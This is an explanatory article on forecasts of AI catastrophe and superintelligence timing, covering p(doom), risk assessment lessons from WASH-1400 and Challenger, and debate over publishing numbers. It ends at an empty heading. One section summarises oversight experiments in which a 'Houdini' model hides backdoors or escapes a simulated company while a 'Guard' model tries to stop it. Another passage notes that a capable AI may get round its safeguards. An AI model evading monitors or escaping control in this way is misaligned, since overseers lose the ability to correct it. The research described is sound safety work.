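# Forecasts of AI risk and superintelligence timing: from probability estimate to headline

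## What an AI forecast says and how the public hears it

A forecast about advanced AI is an estimate of how likely some event is by some date, such as machines matching people at most mental work or causing a catastrophe. Researchers usually think of such a forecast as a set of probabilities spread over many years. The public mostly sees one date or one percentage, and much of the disagreement over AI risk comes from the information this leaves out.

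At the end of 2026, a hypothetical researcher gives human-level AI a 15% chance of existing by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033, and 80% by the end of 2050. An editor could plausibly draw three headlines from this forecast, and someone who saw all three would think that three experts disagreed. "Human-level AI will arrive in 2033, researcher predicts" presents a 50% chance as a firm date, though the researcher thinks it just as likely that human-level AI will arrive later or never. "Human-level AI could be here in two years" is true but omits the 85% chance that it won't be. "Human-level AI may never come, expert concedes" is based on the remaining 20%, which includes arrival in any year after 2050 as well as never.

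### Reading the numbers

The researcher's three figures are points on a probability distribution, a full statement of how likely each possible outcome or date is, adding up to 100%. Year by year, it might look like this:

| Period | Chance that it happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 9% | 24% |
| 2030 | 8% | 32% |
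| 2031 | 7% | 39% |
| 2032 | 6% | 45% |
| 2033 | 5% | 50% |
| 2034 to 2050 | 30% | 80% |
| After 2050, or never | 20% | |

The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, here the end of 2033. The modal year is the single year the forecaster thinks most likely, here 2028, though the forecaster gives it only a 10% chance. The median is five years later because human-level AI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late, which makes the distribution lopsided. The two are easy to confuse. Seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to explain that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were later.

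A probability also needs a horizon, the period it covers, such as "within ten years" or "by 2100". The same hypothetical researcher could truthfully answer "How likely is human-level AI?" with 15% or 80%, depending only on when the period ends.

A conditional forecast applies only if something else is true. In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, gave a 50% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence. Suppose a reader agrees with Irving and thinks there is a 40% chance that anybody builds it this century, with any catastrophe following soon after. That reader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence this century is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. A reporter who quotes the 50% without the condition makes the risk look two and a half times as high as that reader thinks it is.

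### A degree of belief

A probability in an AI forecast is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly a person expects something. The more familiar kind of probability is a long-run frequency, such as a fair die showing a six in about one throw out of six. A degree of belief can apply to an event that will happen once or not at all.

AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* explains the second sense with a sports match. Somebody who thinks team A has a 20% chance of winning should be willing to bet against it at 4 to 1, even if the two teams have never met. Staking $4 to win $1 on A's defeat gains $1 in 80% of cases and loses $4 in 20%, so on average the bettor breaks even. This calculation doesn't use past results, and for human extinction there are none. One can obtain a rate by widening the class to all species, or to every cause of mass death, but the rate then depends heavily on which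 class one chooses.

Nothing external determines the number a forecaster gives. AISafety.info acknowledges that people's estimates change with what they are thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He has also said, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, that anyone who offers such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess".

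Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Several hundred forecasts are enough to measure calibration, though one is not. Tournaments use it to identify superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Their skill may not carry over to a new subject. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI the most.

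Most people outside the field hear a percentage as a failure rate. When an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described AI researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect", in which 10% can stand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. Outsiders compared the estimate to a plane manufacturer's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster, in which case nobody would board.

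The airline comparison is misleading about where the number comes from, because an airline's accident rate is calculated from millions of flights, while the researcher's 10% is a personal degree of belief. The comparison is harder to dismiss as a guide to action. A passenger who sincerely believed that a plane had a 10% chance of crashing would also stay on the ground, even with no statistics to support the belief. That a probability is a degree of belief is a reason to ask how well founded it is, but not a reason to treat 10% as small.

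### AGI, superintelligence and p(doom)

A forecast of when AI will reach a given level is called a timeline, and most timelines concern one of two levels. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A forecaster's dates for the two can be months or decades apart, depending on how quickly they think AGI would lead to superintelligence.

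AGI is the looser term in practice. It was once confined to technical papers, but its meaning has slipped, as Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there" with the model GPT-6 Astra. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has put it two to three years away. Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that Huang and Brockman gave no definition or test. The three may therefore mean different things by AGI and hardly disagree about what the machines can do.

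Even a test leaves room for argument. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Some forecasters avoid the word AGI and pick a milestone an outsider could recognise. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

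A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People usually give the number without a time horizon or conditions. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some possible meanings: the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, the chance of death soon after AGI if AGI comes, and the same for superintelligence. One person could consistently give 3% for the first and 40% for the last. The meaning of "doom" also varies, with some people counting only extinction and others including the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Axios found published figures as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rated doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The figures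 alone can't show how much of that gap comes from disagreement about AI and how much from people answering different questions.

The term p(doom) seems to have originated in a complaint that the programmer Tim Tyler posted in May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the long-term risks of AI. He argued that organisations worried about doom form among the people with the highest p(doom) and raise money in proportion to how high others think it is, so they will promote a high value and be poor sources for the true one. Tyler was replying to another commenter, who had objected that talk of doom was a rather poor trick for making money.

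For more than a decade, p(doom) remained shorthand among the forum's readers and AI researchers. It reached general news in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. In May of that year, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of OpenAI, Google's AI work and Anthropic signed it. The statement gave no probability or date, but readers soon saw probabilities elsewhere. In July, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits explained "P(doom)" to Fortune readers in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* (2023), while arguing that the fears behind it were overblown. By December, Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) was treating the term as slang, in which a high number made someone a "doomer". King objects to this use because people may choose a number to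 align themselves with a group.

### Who makes the forecasts and who repeats them

Company leaders make the forecasts that spread most widely. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted. An early date helps to raise money and attract staff. Some suspect that a warning does too, and many people took the Anthropic researcher's 10% for fear marketing ahead of the company's stock-market listing. A chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, marks everyone who leads or co-founded a frontier AI company as having a conflict of interest, with a note that this is not an accusation of dishonesty. A conflict of interest also doesn't prove that a forecast is wrong. Todd found that company leaders had been only a little too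 optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to come in six to 18 months. Tyler made the same argument against the other side in 2009, and it has the same limit.

Individual researchers mostly share forecasts on their own behalf, either with colleagues who know the technical language or, increasingly, with the public as a warning. Forecasting groups make predictions professionally. The AI Futures Project, the small organisation behind *AI 2027*, says its goal is predictive accuracy, and defends making concrete predictions on the ground that others can check years later who was right.

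Survey panels put the same question to many people so that the answers can be compared. This evens out individual quirks but does little to correct a blind spot that everyone shares. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these, the Navier-Stokes problem. Panel answers can also be hasty. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, describes his own forecasts there as rushed.

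Prediction platforms are websites that pool forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Some average their users' stated probabilities. Others run a market in contracts that pay, say, $1 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30%. Somebody must be able to settle each question beyond dispute, so the questions tend to be about benchmark scores and release dates rather than "doom".

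Journalists who pass on a forecast need something short that readers will notice, while campaigners need a reason to act. Even honest choices about which figure to quote can give readers very different impressions. In a June 2024 interview, Hinton gave two figures, more than 50% based on his own view of the arguments and 10% to 20% after allowing for the views of others. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the first, and Axios quotes the second. Both quotations are accurate, but a reader who sees only one can't tell from it that Hinton gave another figure.

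### From estimate to score

Between the researcher's table and a verdict on it lie seven steps, and different people often take them.

1. The researcher estimates. This means fixing what would count as human-level AI and then spreading 100% over the possible dates, with whatever mixture of models, trends and judgement seems best.
2. The researcher decides whether to give a number at all. A published figure invites checking and misquotation alike; without one, readers have only a word such as "soon".
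3. Somebody summarises. Few people will read nine rows, so the table shrinks to a median (2033), a modal year (2028) or a range, and that choice alone can move the apparent date by five years.
4. Somebody puts the summary into words. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, answered a question about her p(doom) by calling herself an optimist, and on being pressed said 15%.
5. An editor writes the headline, often without having spoken to the researcher.
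6. The researcher revises as evidence comes in. Lifland and colleagues mean to do this regularly, and in August 2026 reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter.
7. Somebody scores the forecast against events. If human-level AI arrives during 2030, the invented researcher will have given it a 32% chance of coming by the end of that year, under a headline that promised 2033.

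## How engineers estimate the chance of a rare failure

The first of those seven steps is making the estimate. Engineers who build reactors and spacecraft have decades of practice at estimating the chance of accidents that have never happened. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, calculates the chance of a rare accident from the chances of the more common failures that would have to combine to cause it. Some researchers now want to apply it to advanced AI. In two well-documented cases from nuclear power and spaceflight, the engineers' estimate, or their doubts about it, never reached the people who relied on it.

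### From a burst pipe to a probability

The first full use of the method was the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), a 1975 assessment of American nuclear power plants by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). To assess a reactor, analysts begin by listing initiating events, the first things that could go wrong, such as a burst pipe that drains the cooling water or a loss of power from the grid.

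For each initiating event, such as a burst pipe, engineers draw an event tree, which runs forward in time and branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. After the pipe bursts, the emergency cooling either starts or doesn't. If it doesn't, the fuel melts, and the containment building then holds or leaks. Each path through the tree is one possible accident.

To build a fault tree, analysts start from one failure, such as emergency cooling that doesn't start, and work backward to its possible causes. If the cooling fails only when two pumps both fail, they connect the pumps with an "and" gate and multiply the two chances of failure. If a pump stops when either its motor or its power supply fails, they connect those causes with an "or" gate and can add their chances if both are small.

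The failure rates come from records of how often pumps, pipes and valves break down, and from estimates of how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes. Engineers can therefore estimate the chance of a whole-system failure that nobody has seen. This was essential in 1975, when American plants of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a core melting.

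Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and either of two backup pumps can then cool the fuel. Each pump fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000. Multiplying this by the rate of burst pipes gives one melted core in 10 million reactor-years.

The pumps may not be independent, though. Bartel's *WASH-1400* (2016), a history of the study, gives the example of two pumps that both fail because of the same incorrect maintenance. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, that cause disables them 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of the time. Separate failures coincide another 0.0095 × 0.0095 of the time, or about 0.00009. The total is 0.00059, or about 1 in 1,700, almost six times the chance for independent pumps. Adding a third pump would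 reduce the chance that all fail to 1 in a million if the pumps were independent, but only to about 1 in 2,000 if the shared cause disabled all three.

The analysts then have to state how uncertain the result is. Records of single pumps say little about how often two fail together, so the 5% may itself be a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both pumps fail |
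|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 5% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 10% | about 1 in 900 |

Analysts also rank the failures by how much each adds to the total. NASA (2016) includes this step in its training on the method as a way to reduce risk. The ranking can be right even when the total is wrong. In this example, improving maintenance reduces the risk more than buying another pump, whether the shared cause accounts for 5% of failures or 10%.

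### The reactor study and its summary

Engineers had been trying to calculate reactor risk for two decades before WASH-1400. Bartel recounts that statisticians at General Electric proposed multiplying probabilities along a "chain of events" in 1953 and gave up within eight months. In the mid-1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year, which the government rightly thought implausibly low. Some experts consulted for a 1957 government report had refused to give any number, because doing so would encourage the belief that one could be found. People who decline to state a p(doom) now make much the same objection.

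The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the new study in 1972 and hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead it. Rasmussen warned at the outset that a shortage of data might make the results inaccurate. After three years and 70 person-years of work, the team estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors the country expected to have by 1980. It estimated that the most likely core melt would kill nobody. It put the chance that any of the 100 reactors would have an accident killing 1,000 people or more at 1 in a million per year, which the executive summary compared to the chance of a meteor killing as many in an American population centre.

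The summary gave error ranges in notes under its graphs, but its text and the publicity left them out. According to the notes, the probabilities could be five times too high or too low, so the chance of a melted core could be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics objected that a poker player can calculate those odds exactly, while the reactor figure relied on a good deal of judgement.

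Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed a seven-member panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and recommended using it more widely, but they could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The study's team had treated common-cause failures inadequately, which made reactors look safer than they were, but had also given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made reactors look more dangerous. The panel was certain only that the error ranges were too narrow, and wrote, "We cannot say by how much." It also pointed out that no event tree or fault tree can be complete, so analysts can at best show that what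 they left out is probably small.

Reactors had not run long enough to confirm the study's figure. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melting. By the usual statistical standard, that record rules out only a rate above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The study's figure was 200 times lower, so the case for a rate that far below the limit depended on the calculation. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the panel, doubted that the method could give high confidence in a figure far below the limit set by experience.

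The panel was harshest about the executive summary, the part most policymakers and members of the public had read, calling it "a poor description of the contents of the report". Lewis told the commissioners that it was written as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks. In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. The commission told its staff to include the panel's report with every future copy of the study. The commission also supported wider use of the method, especially for comparing one design or accident with another.

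News coverage mostly missed that distinction. The Washington Post's headline was "'75 Report on Reactor Safety Is Called Unreliable by NRC", and The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* told television viewers that some of the government's reassurance had been unfounded. The public had first heard that a deadly reactor accident was as unlikely as a deadly meteor, and then that the study behind that claim was worthless. Lewis's panel had found that the number could be too high or too low by an unknown amount, which neither message conveyed.

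The electricity industry's research institute thought the panel too severe. In its reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the institute concluded that the study was more likely to have overestimated the risk than underestimated it, and that any underestimate was by a factor of less than four. Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. If the study's figure was right, the chance of a melted core in 300 reactor-years was about 1.5%, or 7% at the upper end of its error range. The accident therefore counts against the figure but doesn't refute it. Forty years later, Robert Budnitz, who had served on Lewis's panel, called the study's frequencies "more or less right".

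The Three Mile Island accident supported the study's ranking of risks. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the danger, and both played a part in the accident. The NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* that the method returned to favour once regulators used it to make reactors safer and stopped trying to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies. The inputs are still disputed. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that analysts assumed plants had no design faults and never broke safety rules, despite more than a thousand reported violations a year.

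### Two figures for the same shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, described estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from NASA's managers. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

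The engineers didn't agree among themselves either. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated the chance of main engine failure at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The managers again said 1 in 100,000.

Past launches supported the higher figures. Louis Ullian, the launch range's safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets like the shuttle's boosters had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of these were new designs, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for a mature rocket, or perhaps a little below 1 in 100 with special care. Managers replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought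 to be. The managers seem to have treated a requirement as an estimate.

Feynman made his own estimate for the engines from a short record. They had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with 13 failures in the first half of that time and three in the second. Engineers had probably fixed most of the causes, but Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. A flight takes about 500 seconds of engine time, so each engine would fail about once in 500 flights, not counting failures from known faults that engineers hadn't yet fixed.

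Managers also treated earlier successes as proof of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on previous flights, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. Tests had shown that a seal failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman answered that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

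A run of successful flights is weak evidence about the chance of a rare failure. Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. The chance of 24 safe flights beforehand was 79% if the true risk was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, and 99.98% if it was 1 in 100,000, as managers did. Those flights were therefore barely any help in choosing between the two estimates. The disaster was much stronger evidence, because the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights is 22% on the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 on the managers'. By the time NASA retired the fleet in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

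Feynman said the most serious consequence of the managers' figure was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly in the shuttle as if it were as safe as an airliner (reproduced on the weblog Laboratorium, 2003). One of the dead was Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher. Feynman allowed that the managers might have sincerely believed their figure, but said this would mean that they and their engineers had hardly talked to each other. NASA has since made extensive use of quantitative risk assessment, as Safie and Fuller describe.

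### What carries over to AI

Reactor analysts had failure records for pumps and valves, and they understood how fuel melts. Feynman had thousands of rocket launches to count. Someone estimating the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe has very little such data or understanding. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues for using the method anyway, but explains where it is hard to apply. An analyst can combine the failure rates of a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts that each have a failure rate. The mechanism can also change when developers retrain a system or release a new version. Worse, a capable AI, unlike a pump, may find a way around its safeguards that no analyst has included in the tree.

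Repeated trials help with some of this, because a developer can run a model thousands of times on the same task and count the mistakes. But as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, tests of dangerous abilities establish only a minimum for what a model can do. If testers fail to get a model to do something, the model may be incapable of it or the testers may not have found the right approach. Many forecasts of catastrophe also concern systems that nobody has built. Common causes are a problem when a company uses one AI to check another, as they are with two backup pumps. If the company trained both AIs on similar data, they may miss the same things.

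Wisakanto and colleagues keep the structure of this method but use less precise estimates. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access. They trace how each could lead to harm in society, then place the likelihood and severity of that harm in bands that typically span a factor of ten. Their evidence includes test results, inspection of the model's internals, experience with comparable systems and expert judgement. They write down their assumptions at each stage, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

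The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they widen quickly when an assessor multiplies them. If a catastrophe needs three things to happen, and each has a chance of between 1% and 10%, the combined chance is anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for sorting risks into coarse categories, and the same criticism partly applies to their own bands. Still, a numerical band with written reasons gives critics something definite to dispute, while many current assessments leave their assumptions unstated. But the inputs are still largely judgements, as they are when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of a series of premises about power-seeking AI. For cases without enough data, Lewis's panel recommended using the trees to find out how accidents could happen, and stating what was not known without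 pressure to put a number on it.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), including the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, try to replace some of the judgement with measurement. They point out that American regulators limit the chance of core damage in a reactor to 1 in 10,000 per year, while nobody has a comparable figure for losing control of AI. They propose estimating a "Compton constant", the probability that superintelligence escapes human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who, in a story they call apocryphal, supported the first atomic bomb test after calculating that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000.

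The researchers start with games between AI models. A "Guard", usually the weaker model, tries to stop a "Houdini" from, for example, hiding a backdoor in computer code or talking its way out of a simulated company. The researchers convert the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 10 games in 11. They then measure how skill in each role rises with a model's general ability, which they take from ratings based on people's votes between chatbots. Finally, they consider a chain in which people use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee a stronger one still. Control lasts only if every stage succeeds, so they multiply the stages' chances of success to get the overall chance.

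When the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the calculated chance of successful oversight ranged from 9% to 52%, depending on the game. The 52% came from a game in which the Guard judges a debate between two models and would be right 50% of the time by guessing at random.

Subtracting those figures from 100% gives a chance of failure between 48% and 91%. Engels and colleagues don't present this as the chance of losing control of AI, though a careless headline could. They say that the method would estimate the Compton constant only with more realistic tests, and that their games are simplified and use models instructed to deceive. Multiplying the stages also assumes that they are independent, like the pumps in the first calculation. The researchers acknowledge that links between real stages could make the errors larger or smaller. To compute its own constant,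 a company would have to solve these problems and also assume that trends among existing models continue for systems much more capable than any it had tested.

The Compton constant, *p*, is the chance that a single attempt to keep control of AI fails. If developers repeat the attempt with each new generation of AI, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one attempt a year and a 10% risk each time, that chance falls to half in about six and a half years, compared with about 69 years at a 1% risk. Engels and colleagues therefore want to know how often the risk recurs as well as how large it is, since policy might reduce the number of attempts even if nobody can reduce *p*.

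## Deciding whether to put a number on AI catastrophe

Engels and colleagues could count how often one AI model beat another, but most people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have only their own judgement to go on, and some would rather not give a figure. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks the chance that AI wipes out humanity is above zero but has "never known how to put an exact number" on it, according to *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026). Others describe the risk in words. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

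Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, though he calls such figures guesses. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The two remarks are consistent, since a person can have a best guess and know how little supports it, but whether to publish that guess is a separate decision.

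### The case for a number

Readers of a phrase like "meaningful risk" have to supply the number themselves. Two months after that warning, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "maybe" a 20% chance that within a year AI would leave them dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). Christiano may have grown more worried in between, but someone who thought the risk was 1% could have agreed with every word in September and learned only from the November figure that they disagreed by a factor of 20. For the same reason, the *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked reviewers of a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith for probabilities even on loosely defined claims, and described rough numbers as preferable to words such as "plausible" or "significant risk".

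Numbers also let people compare a danger with the cost of preventing it. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The measure is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if no official has named a figure. On this view, refusing to give a number only keeps critics from seeing what the government has assumed.

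People already act on degrees of belief about one-off events. Investors, for example, pay less for a company's shares when they think it is more likely to go bankrupt, even though a company can usually go bankrupt only once. Even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) is the best-known critique of AI risk estimates, largely accept probabilities for unique events in principle. They object that these estimates have almost no basis.

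### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, limit their argument to public policy. They think a government owes people an explanation before it restricts their freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and they argue that all three fail for AI catastrophe.

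The first method is to count similar past events, known as a reference class. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts. For extinction by AI, none of the classes people have tried, including the industrial revolution, is much help in predicting whether companies will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

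The second way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to work out how large an impact would need to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments and companies do, and there is no comparable theory of either.

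That leaves the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good track record is little evidence that someone can forecast very rare events. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under one common scoring method, each would have to make around 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect forecasters to tend to overestimate AI risk, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks.

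One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. The two also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They answer a related worry by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a defensible political principle but no reason to think the danger is small.

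Later evidence has also weakened their claim that if one had to rely on anybody's estimates, it should be those of superforecasters, who put the risk much lower than AI experts did. In Todd's comparison, AI experts predicted recent AI progress better than superforecasters did. This removes one reason for preferring the lower figures, but it doesn't settle whose p(doom) is more accurate, because forecasters who are right about progress can still be wrong about extinction.

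Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, takes AI risk very seriously but sympathises with Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for evidence. She thinks that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, the result would more likely be vaccine bans and other bad policies than thoughtful rules for AI. But she worries that science may be too slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and by her reckoning a scientific consensus took about 80 more years. There is much less time with AI than there was with climate change. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 slightly slowed experienced programmers. When they tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design failed because programmers dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working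 without AI.

### Borrowed authority

In September 2026, several critics responded to Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose estimate of more than 10% had alarmed the public. Gold (2026), a software engineer, argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear a percentage from an "alignment science lead" assume it is an expert estimate. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. Gold thinks researchers should warn the public and explain how things could go wrong without giving a number.

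Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", backed by the speaker's reputation rather than data. She added that averaging many hunches only produces another hunch. She also thinks the figures distract from harm AI is already doing, such as a scam that used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Wright suspects that company leaders use the number to present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can build it safely.

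The complaint about authority is partly about the audience. Gold accepts that technical people can usefully compare and update their beliefs using such estimates, so the harm comes when people repeat the number without saying that it is a personal judgement. Neither present harms nor a company's motives show whether 10% is too high.

Harford has a different doubt, which would apply even to an accurate number. He retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a large mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what form that power would take. Much of the demand went to laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a regulator who learns that the risk of catastrophe is 10% still doesn't know whether to guard against hacking, engineered diseases or something else.

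### Acting without a number

Christiano closed a talk at the Hinton Lectures by saying that the danger was plausible enough to prepare for, whether people thought the probability was 5%, 50% or 90%. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, agrees and applies the argument to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Interpretability could help people notice trouble in time if the odds are high, or help show that the odds are low if they are, although failing to find a problem is weak evidence that none exists.

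Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the opposite position, and recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* instead proposes a threshold, arguing that even a 1% chance that people will develop technology within a decade that humanity might not survive warrants precautions and urgent research. A threshold like this requires much less precision than a p(doom), because a person only has to decide whether the risk is above or below it.

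These arguments work best for cheap measures. Suppose that a long pause in AI development would cost $5 trillion and halve the chance of the $100 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example. The pause is worth its cost only if that chance is above 10%. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 50% could therefore agree on the $10 billion measure and disagree about the pause. Henry concedes that how much to spend should depend on the odds. Someone who declines to give a number can still make a good case for research and monitoring, but will struggle to say how large a sacrifice is justified.

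### Carlsmith's six stages

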